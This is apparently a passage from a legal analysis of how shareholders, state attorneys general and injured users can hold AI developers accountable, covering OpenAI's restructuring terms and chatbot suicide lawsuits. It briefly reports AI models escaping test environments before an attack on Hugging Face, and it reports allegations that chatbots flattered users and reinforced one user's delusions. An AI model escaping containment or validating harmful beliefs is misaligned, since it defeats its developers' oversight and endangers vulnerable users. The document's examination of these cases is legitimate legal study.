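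The developer would answer that releasing a powerful model is a business risk, and that judging such risks is the board's job. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis, largely for this reason. Delaware judges are much stricter about lawbreaking, because directors may not knowingly let a company break the law even when doing so is profitable. California's frontier AI law therefore helps shareholders, although they can't sue under it, because it makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own safety framework. Directors who knowingly allow such a violation are much more vulnerable to a shareholder suit than directors who took a bad risk.

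Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Shareholders have since filed several AI-related suits elsewhere, but about other subjects. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* describes an August case against Apple's directors. A November complaint accuses Alphabet's board of ignoring red flags about training on creative works and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. A pension fund's privacy suit, covered in Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026), cites more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general. Copyright and privacy are natural subjects for shareholder suits because violations have already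 cost these companies money, while safety problems with AI models have so far cost developers much less.

### Misleading investors about safety

An investor who sues for securities fraud has to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material (important to a reasonable investor), and that the company lied deliberately or was extremely reckless. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. Under a 1995 federal law, the complaint must contain facts that strongly suggest intent, and discovery usually can't begin until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss. Plaintiffs therefore need evidence of what executives were thinking before they can demand the executives' emails.

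As in consumer cases, vague assurances rarely support a suit. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders who said the company's ethics code was misleading because its chief executive had violated it. The court considered such a code aspirational. Specific statements are riskier. Massey Energy, a coal producer, had published accident rates and boasted of its safety record before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010. A judge let the investors' suit proceed, and it settled for $265 million. An AI developer that reports having tested every model in a sealed environment is therefore more exposed to a shareholder suit than one that only calls safety its priority.

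Frank warnings also protect a company. Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Investors who bought shares after that would struggle to argue that they weren't warned AI was dangerous. But a company can still mislead investors by describing a problem as a possibility when it has already happened. Alphabet paid $350 million to settle a suit of this kind, over a security flaw in its Google+ social network that it had found but not disclosed.

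Going public makes these suits easier. If shares trade on an efficient market, a court can presume that investors relied on the company's public statements, which makes a class action practical. People who bought in the offering can also sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving intent. That is probably the best securities claim available to Anthropic's new shareholders if the filing misdescribes its safety practices and the share price falls. The main AI securities suit of the summer, described in Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*, was about copyright and Microsoft's competitive position rather than safety.

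### Getting at the company's records

Shareholders in a derivative suit have to give detailed facts before discovery starts. Delaware law helps them get those facts by letting them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The plaintiffs in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases based their complaints on records they got this way.

In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. They can now normally see only a list of formal documents, chiefly board minutes, the materials directors received, and recent financial statements. To get emails, they must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. The change hardly weakens a claim like the one against Blue Bell, since minutes are enough to show that a board never discussed safety. It weakens a claim that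 directors ignored warnings more. If a safety researcher warned an executive in a chat message and nobody put the warning in the board's papers, a shareholder will probably never find it.

A move to Texas would restrict shareholders further. Since 2025, a listed Texas company has been able to require shareholders to hold a stake of up to 3% to bring any derivative suit, or $45 billion at a company worth $1.5 trillion. Delaware has no minimum for oversight claims. Texas law also excludes most emails and text messages from the records shareholders can inspect. SpaceX has moved there, and some shareholders want Anthropic and OpenAI to stay in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026).

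### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's safety framework used to commit the company to pausing if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitments in February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as confirming that the company will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Someone who had relied on the old promise would have struggled to sue over the change.

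| Possible plaintiff | Claim | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Charitable trust | Anthropic was never a charity and raised money by selling shares |
| Shareholder in February 2026 | Balancing duty | The 2% threshold; the protection for informed decisions |
| Shareholder in February 2026 | Oversight | Changing a policy deliberately is not a failure to monitor, and the change had not yet harmed the company |
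| Investor who bought before the change | Securities fraud | No proof that Anthropic did not mean the promise when it made it; the company's value kept rising |
| Investor who bought in November 2026 | Any of these | The change was already public, and a derivative plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the wrong |
| User | Products liability or negligence | The change itself injured nobody |
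| California's attorney general | AI safety statute or consumer protection | A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons; a sincere promise is not deceptive |

The balancing claim comes closest to the real complaint, which is that Anthropic gave up safety for growth. But the board could answer that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the company's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as the founders' belief. A judge might think this self-serving, but could hardly call it something no sensible person would approve.

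A suit would be much stronger if internal messages showed that executives never intended to pause, which would support a claim for deception. It would also be much stronger if Anthropic had kept the commitment in its published framework and then quietly broken it. California could then have sought penalties, and shareholders could have accused directors of knowingly allowing illegal conduct. California's November suit against OpenAI is of this more promising type because it accuses the company of "failing to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Current law therefore makes it safer for a developer to withdraw a promise openly than to leave it in place and fail to meet it.

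### Mission guardians and their limits

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission without going to court. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three more. The trust helps nominate the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control must consent. Gadinis concludes that the trust may not be able to remove a majority of the board.

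In a paper described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, warn that giving guardians more power could harm the mission they are meant to protect. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever then gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board fired Altman in 2023, had to take him back within days, and lost its safety-minded members.

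Fried prefers Anthropic's design because a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. He expects trustees who know this to push the company gently and back off if investors strongly object. Since the listing, the founders have held 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz thinks they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Insiders may therefore now restrain the trustees more than outside investors do.

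Three companies are very weak evidence for a general rule. Unilever's loss of more than $20 billion in market value also had other causes, including an unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business. But the OpenAI episode supports Weiss's broader argument that formal control is worth little if someone else controls the money, the computing power or the staff. Weiss adds that even sincere outside guardians may know too little about the technology to spot a danger. Weiss also expects few lawsuits at startups, because suing damages an investor's reputation in Silicon Valley. This deterrent will be weaker at Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares.

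### Shareholders profit from speed

All of these claims depend on shareholders wanting the company to be careful. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer worth $1.5 trillion 2% of its value, or $30 billion. The pause would also lower the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and does $5 trillion of damage to everyone else by one percentage point. That would save shareholders $15 billion in expected losses and everyone else $50 billion. Society would come out $35 billion ahead, but shareholders would lose $15 billion, so their shares give them no financial reason to demand the pause.

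Pension funds and index funds might see the pause differently because they own shares in nearly every listed company. If half the outside damage fell on other listed companies, the pause would save investors who owned the whole market another $25 billion, making it worth its cost to them. But Delaware law gives them little help. In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit that made a similar argument against Meta's directors, holding that they owe their duties to shareholders as investors in Meta, not as owners of other companies. The argument has a better chance at a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider the people the company affects.

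A shareholder can also have motives other than profit. A foundation that cares about AI safety could now buy $2 million of Anthropic stock, hold it as an investment, and be ready to challenge the next decision it considers reckless. That makes a test case more likely than it was a year ago, although other investors could not vote out directors the founders support, because the founders have a majority.

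### A ruling that would settle the question

Delaware's supreme court would have to decide whether directors must monitor the danger a model poses to outsiders even when the company is breaking no law. If the court treated that danger as mission critical, as it did listeria at Blue Bell, boards would need a working system for hearing about safety failures. If it treated the danger as ordinary business risk, oversight claims would be limited mostly to violations of statutes like California's. Shareholders filed the two Alphabet suits in a federal court in California, which can apply Delaware's law but cannot settle it.

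The other question is what a public benefit corporation's board must do to show that it balanced its duties. In Fortune, Gadinis proposes a "social business judgment standard", under which judges would examine how a company makes safety decisions. They would look for documented expert advice, named officers responsible for acting when a model crosses a danger threshold, and audits that go to an independent board committee. Judges are badly placed to decide how much safety is worth, and this standard would not require them to. A board could follow every step and still release a dangerous model, but it would have to record its reasons in the board papers that shareholders can still inspect.

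## Can attorneys general enforce the terms of OpenAI's restructuring?

Musk lost because he sued too late, and shareholders can do little about a board that follows a sensible process. Attorneys general face fewer obstacles. A charity still controls OpenAI, and attorneys general supervise charities for the public, so they can sue without having donated or bought shares. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware got written promises from OpenAI about safety and control without having to sue.

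### How two states won terms without a suit

The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general is the main supervisor of charitable trusts and their assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. If directors divert the assets, the attorney general can ask a court to block the transaction, order the property returned or remove the directors.

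OpenAI's first plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says his investigation lasted about a year and a half.

The states had leverage because a suit by either one could have delayed the restructuring for years, and $6.6 billion of OpenAI's funding depended on completing it. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the first plan and agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) still maintained that it was "fully compliant with its legal obligations". Five more months of talks produced the restructuring agreements: a memorandum signed by OpenAI and Bonta's office, and a statement from Jennings that she did not object.

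### What a court could order

The two documents have nearly the same terms. The table covers the five most important terms in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office.

| Term | How a breach would come to light | Who could act | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Minutes, testimony or a whistleblower, since outsiders see only the decision | The attorneys general; the Foundation, by replacing directors; in principle a shareholder, because the rule is in the company's charter | A declaration that directors broke the rule; a new decision that ignores profit |
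| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | A charter amendment, which is a public record; advance notice to the states | The attorneys general; the Foundation | An injunction that blocks or reverses the change |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release | Committee members would know if the company released a model they had halted | The Foundation, under a contract with the company; the attorneys general | An injunction against the release |
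| Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | The published list of directors | The attorneys general | An appointment by a fixed date |
| The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Anyone can look for the report | The attorneys general | Publication by a fixed date |

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the state and OpenAI are parties to the agreement, so an advocacy group that spots a breach can complain to Bonta but can't sue to enforce it. The memorandum contains no penalties, so OpenAI would face punishment only if the state won a court order and the company then disobeyed it.

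The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues is the most valuable term for safety and the hardest to enforce. The memorandum does not define these issues. Deciding whether to test a model for another month clearly counts, but cutting the safety team's budget or signing a military contract might not. Directors could also consider profit as a means to the mission. Suppose they are deciding whether to delay a model for two months, at a cost of $2 billion in revenue. They may not count this as a loss to shareholders, but OpenAI became a business to pay for its mission, so a director could count it as a loss to the mission. The state would need very frank minutes or emails to prove that the director was really thinking of shareholders.

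The committee's authority is clearer, because it can stop a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. But the committee is not required to use this power, so it would not breach the term by never halting a release. The state would have to argue instead that its members had neglected their duties of loyalty and care to the charity. The committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution, and the company must give it an "effective approval right" by contract, but the details are not public. Bonta's office is entitled to a copy of the contract, so the state can still enforce it.

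The Foundation controls the company's board through special shares, which the Foundation's directors can choose to give up. California would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a change in the company's control or mission, and it could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. It could not veto the change, so it would have those 21 days to persuade a judge to intervene. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the directors they have the power to dismiss are largely themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

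Several other terms are too loose to enforce except in extreme cases:

- OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, and almost any measure would satisfy that.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies.
- The annual report must demonstrate progress toward the mission, but the memorandum does not list anything it has to contain. A judge could order OpenAI to publish a report but would struggle to reject a glossy brochure.
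- Delaware expects the company to follow the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. In it OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. No court could easily decide when a rival was close enough or careful enough.

### The first year

The fullest public check on compliance is a September review from Not For Private Gain (2026). Its authors, who work for the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, describe the restructuring as a "major loss for the public" but found no clear breach. Of 20 terms, they rated five as met and eight as presumably met, meaning they saw no sign of a violation but couldn't confirm compliance. They rated three as potentially broken, one as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two were not yet due.

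They credit OpenAI with leaving the Foundation's formal powers intact and with pausing some work on its Astra model as the model neared a critical level of hacking ability. They also note that, according to trial testimony, the committee has delayed some releases.

The review's most serious charge is that OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule, and its main evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence of poor safety practice but weak evidence of a breach, because the rule limits what directors may consider and does not require them to decide well. Employees also made most of the choices before the attack, and the review doesn't establish whether the committee heard about earlier escapes from test environments.

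They also suspect that the Foundation lacks the resources to supervise the company. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, had no chief executive by September, and had no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. The memorandum is surprisingly strong on this point, requiring the company to supply the staff and services the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and letting the Foundation's board settle any disagreement. But the Foundation has to ask for this help, and its board, made up mostly of the company's own directors, may not do so. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

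Another complaint concerns OpenAI's safety frameworks. In its main one, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it will review the document at least once a year, but it has not updated it since April 2025. In May 2026 it published a narrower framework to comply with California's AI safety law. Not For Private Gain points out that the new framework lacks the older one's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards it had promised. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods (Fortune, 2026). None of this clearly breaches the restructuring agreements, because they don't require OpenAI to follow any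 particular framework.

Much of what the reviewers wanted to know is not public, including how OpenAI defines a safety decision, what the committee's contract contains, whether the company has set up the required board committees, and what its executives tell the attorneys general at their regular meetings. The states know at least some of this, so OpenAI's compliance may look much better or much worse to them than it does to the company's critics.

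OpenAI met the deadline for a second independent director seven weeks early, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9. Christiano is a safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and can attend company board meetings without a vote. The Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the two states and said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, accepts in its *OpenAI Report Card* that the appointment met the requirement, but objects that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. The memorandum literally called for a "current" director to become nonprofit-only, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Suing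 over that word would be a waste of time, because a newcomer is probably more independent.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its annual report by early December 2026. If the first year ran from the restructuring, the report was due by October 28. But the memorandum sets no date, and OpenAI could argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of December. A letter from Bonta would probably settle this faster than a lawsuit.

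### The request to reopen the deal

In May 2026, during the Musk trial, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to go beyond checking compliance and revisit the agreement itself, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition argued that the trial evidence showed OpenAI's leaders judging the company's structure by what they stood to gain, and that text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives raised doubts about the board's independence. It asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects them. One member, Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta.

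That accusation matters legally because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having left out no facts material to his review. He also reserved all of the state's rights. If a trial exhibit showed that OpenAI had hidden such a fact, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

Events after October 2025 are less useful for this purpose. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the coalition also asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and lists Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, as owners of Cerebras shares. The contract could support a claim that directors had a conflict of interest. But OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum, so it would show that OpenAI misled the state only if the deal was already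 under discussion at the time of the memorandum and OpenAI concealed it.

Bonta does not appear to have reopened the agreement. His November suit against OpenAI concerns how it secured its models and what it told the public about them. If he did reopen the agreement, a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring, since investors put another $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. A transfer of shares to the Foundation would be more realistic, with each additional 1% of the company worth about $8.5 billion at that valuation.

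### Was it a good bargain?

Supporters say the states won binding safety terms without years of litigation. In his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while leaving the company room to compete. Jennings got her terms about a year after she opened her review, while Musk spent almost two years on the case that went to trial and won nothing. A state suit would also have begun with arguments over how far Bonta's authority reached and whether California or Delaware law applied. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain itself called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first plan.

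Critics answer that the states gave up their strongest claim, that OpenAI was turning a charity's property over to private investors. An attorney general could have brought this claim without the standing and timing problems Musk faced, and the best time to bring it was before the restructuring closed. The charity also lost its right to everything above the old limits on investors' returns. The new arrangement is safer for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well, but far worse if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders hoped for. Suppose the old limits would have held investors and employees to $500 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old structure, compared with $1.3 trillion from its 26% stake under the new one. If OpenAI paid out only $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the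 old structure and $104 billion under the new one.

The critics are right that the states can no longer realistically stop the restructuring. But Bonta did not promise to overlook later misconduct, so the bargain was reasonable if the states are willing to enforce it. The first big test is the stock market listing, which OpenAI expects in 2027 or sooner. The supporters' case will be stronger if the Foundation keeps its special shares and the committee keeps its approval right. It would be stronger still if the committee halted a lucrative model over executives' objections and the company complied, or if a state took a disputed safety decision to court and won. The critics would have the better case if records showed directors weighing revenue in a safety decision and neither state acted, or if the Foundation gave up control and the 21 days passed without a challenge.

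## Can injured users' suits make AI products safer?

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents asked the court for something much more specific than the loose promise OpenAI later made to California about protecting teenagers.

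### The Raines' case

Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims. In four of them, the Raines accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT badly and of failing to warn users about its dangers, making each accusation under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth is for unfair competition under California law. The sixth, wrongful death, is for the parents' own loss, and the seventh, a survival action, is for what Adam could have claimed if he had lived.

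The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nobody acted on the flags and ChatGPT never ended a conversation. They argue that because ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, OpenAI already had a safer design and chose not to use it for self-harm.

The plaintiffs blame a hurried launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google planned to present a new model. According to the complaint, Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint's best evidence comes from OpenAI's later tests. When testers asked one harmful question at a time, GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions. In longer conversations, which are closer to how people in distress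 use a chatbot, it scored 73.5%. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025, more than a year after the launch.

The Raines want damages and an injunction requiring age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, alerts to parents, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Their request for the injunction rests on the unfair competition claim, which requires a loss of money or property. Adam's loss was his monthly ChatGPT subscription fee, so an order to redesign ChatGPT for everyone may depend on his having paid for it. The family of someone who used the free version would find it harder to get such an order.

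OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The referrals support OpenAI's argument on causation, but they also suggest that the system detected a crisis that many times and continued the conversation.

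### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, so OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They could still win on their negligence claims, but they would need much more evidence from inside the company.

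Courts have long separated a product from the ideas in it. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected a products liability claim by two people who fell gravely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the book was a product but the advice in it was not. The families therefore sue over how ChatGPT works. They object to its tendency to agree with users, to a memory feature that OpenAI turned on by default, and to the lack of an automatic cutoff.

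*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of this approach. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. He had become closely attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. According to National Law Review, Conway treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims concerned its design features.

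Judge Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for the app and that Google's researchers had studied the dangers. The judge held that if those allegations were true, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. Under her reasoning, a company that supplies a model could be liable even if another company runs the chatbot.

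### Immunity and free speech

The federal immunity in Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because it covers only what other people post, while the company's own model writes the chatbot's replies. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. Even when users wrote the harmful material, claims about design help plaintiffs avoid Section 230, as they did in a California case that Meta and YouTube lost before a jury in March 2026, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

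Free speech is a more serious obstacle. In a motion quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, Character Technologies argued that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and products liability claims over harmful speech, including speech blamed for a suicide. A California appeals court rejected such a claim in 1988 from parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's death. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote.

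Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video game characters, which are protected, without explaining why words that a language model strings together communicate ideas in the same way. The judge left open whether the output is protected, although Tech Justice Law, which helped represent Garcia, summarized the ruling as a finding that it is not.

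Critics think she should have answered the question. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes her as clearly uncomfortable with it, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was a mistake. The critics have a point, because readers find ideas in a chatbot's answers whether or not anyone intended them. But protecting the answers as speech would not necessarily protect every design choice. Requiring ChatGPT to end certain conversations with a child resembles requiring an ordinary safety feature, while requiring it to flatter people less is much closer to regulating what it can say. The Raines would therefore do well to emphasize the requirement to end conversations.

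No appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE, a free speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at that stage. In January 2026 Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The early ruling has been influential, but it doesn't bind other judges, and no jury tested the facts behind it.

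### Tracing the harm to a design choice

The family has to connect the death to a particular defect in ChatGPT, not just show that the chatbot was involved. In California, the defect must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the death. Many courts have also treated suicide as an independent act that relieves others of responsibility, though with exceptions. The families' lawyers have an unusual advantage because the conversations are saved. The lawyers can use them to show what the user wrote, what the chatbot answered, and where a safeguard could have taken effect, but not what the person would have done if it had.

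The ordinary standard of proof can let a company escape liability for omitting a safeguard that would have saved many lives. Suppose 100 users died in similar circumstances, an automatic cutoff would have saved 40 of them, and nothing shows which 40. Each family could show only a 40% chance that the cutoff would have helped, so a court that required "more likely than not" would reject all 100 claims. If the cutoff would have saved 60, all 100 families could win. The substantial factor test may relax this requirement, and transcripts help to distinguish the cases, but OpenAI emphasizes Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts to cast doubt on whether a safeguard would have saved him.

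For the allegation about rushed testing, the Raines would have to show both that a longer review would have found the problem and that OpenAI would then have fixed it or delayed the launch. The 73.5% score supports the first point, since the failure appeared once the company tested for it. Evidence on the second would have to come from OpenAI's records and witnesses.

Causation is even harder to prove when a user injures someone else. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument looks weaker in seven suits over a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The families allege that OpenAI had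 flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

### The coordinated cases

The main group of suits against OpenAI is now in San Francisco. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven cases for six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide (Fortune, 2025). They asked California's courts to handle these cases together with the Raines' case. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on February 3, 2026, and added four more cases, making twelve (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Proceeding No. 5431, 2026).

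In a coordinated proceeding, unlike a class action, each family keeps its own claim and has to prove its own injury, while one judge manages the evidence and legal questions the cases share. The lawyers who requested coordination expected to exchange terabytes of data, which would be very expensive to repeat in every case. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank handling the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself.

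The Raines had reason to worry about delay. Judge Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, and blocked discovery motions and challenges to the complaints. In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still choosing lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. He appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee, and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

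By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Nearly sixteen months after the first complaint, Judge Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or decided whether ChatGPT is a product, the first legal question in the families' case.

A federal judge may answer this question first. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, Adams's son, sued OpenAI in federal court in December 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because of the state proceedings, but he refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state case concerns the killing of Adams and the federal case concerns Soelberg's suicide, and Seeborg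 noted that OpenAI may have known different things about the two risks. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault, but his ruling lets a second court consider the same model.

### What changed after the suits

Both companies changed their products. In the fall of 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI said it would stop letting users under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, a large concession for a company whose business is conversation. OpenAI published a post about helping people in crisis on the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted. The following month, it introduced parental controls, which the Raines had asked for in their complaint.

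The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but developers came under other pressure in the same months. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, California passed a law on them in October, and parents testified in Congress. The suits contributed to some of this pressure by giving reporters and lawmakers detailed accounts of what the chatbots had written. They probably sped up protections for teenagers, but the public record doesn't show how much would have happened without them.

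If the later complaints are accurate, the changes did not solve the problem. Charbel Habib alleges that his 15-year-old son told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in March 2026 and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The boy died the next month. OpenAI's score on the manipulation benchmark that Hilbert cites also dropped when the company was already facing several of these suits.

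Companies sometimes hesitate to fix a product during a lawsuit because the fix might look like an admission of fault. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove that the old design was defective. California's supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in 1974, reasoning that a mass producer would not risk many more injuries just to keep one piece of evidence from a jury. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines might therefore be able to use OpenAI's parental controls as evidence against the company, but Soelberg's estate could not use them to prove a defect in federal court.

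The clearest effect of any user suit so far was much narrower, and it shows that courts can move quickly when one person is in danger and the remedy is simple. In April 2026 a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off ChatGPT. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that within days the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs.

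### Harms these suits cannot reach

Unlike that woman, who could point to a particular man and a particular threat, someone who fears that a future model will help cause a catastrophe can point only to a possible injury that everyone shares. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt a court would hear such a case before anything happened. A judge would have to predict both what the model will do and what would stop it.

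Most individual suits also can't address small harms to a great many people. If a chatbot makes 50 million people slightly lonelier or slightly worse at judging their own ideas, few of them could prove the chatbot was responsible, and their injuries would probably vary too much for a class action. Bernard and Hendrix describe a proposed class action against OpenAI, filed in October 2026, over the collection of children's data. That complaint fits a group claim better because the company either collected the data or didn't.

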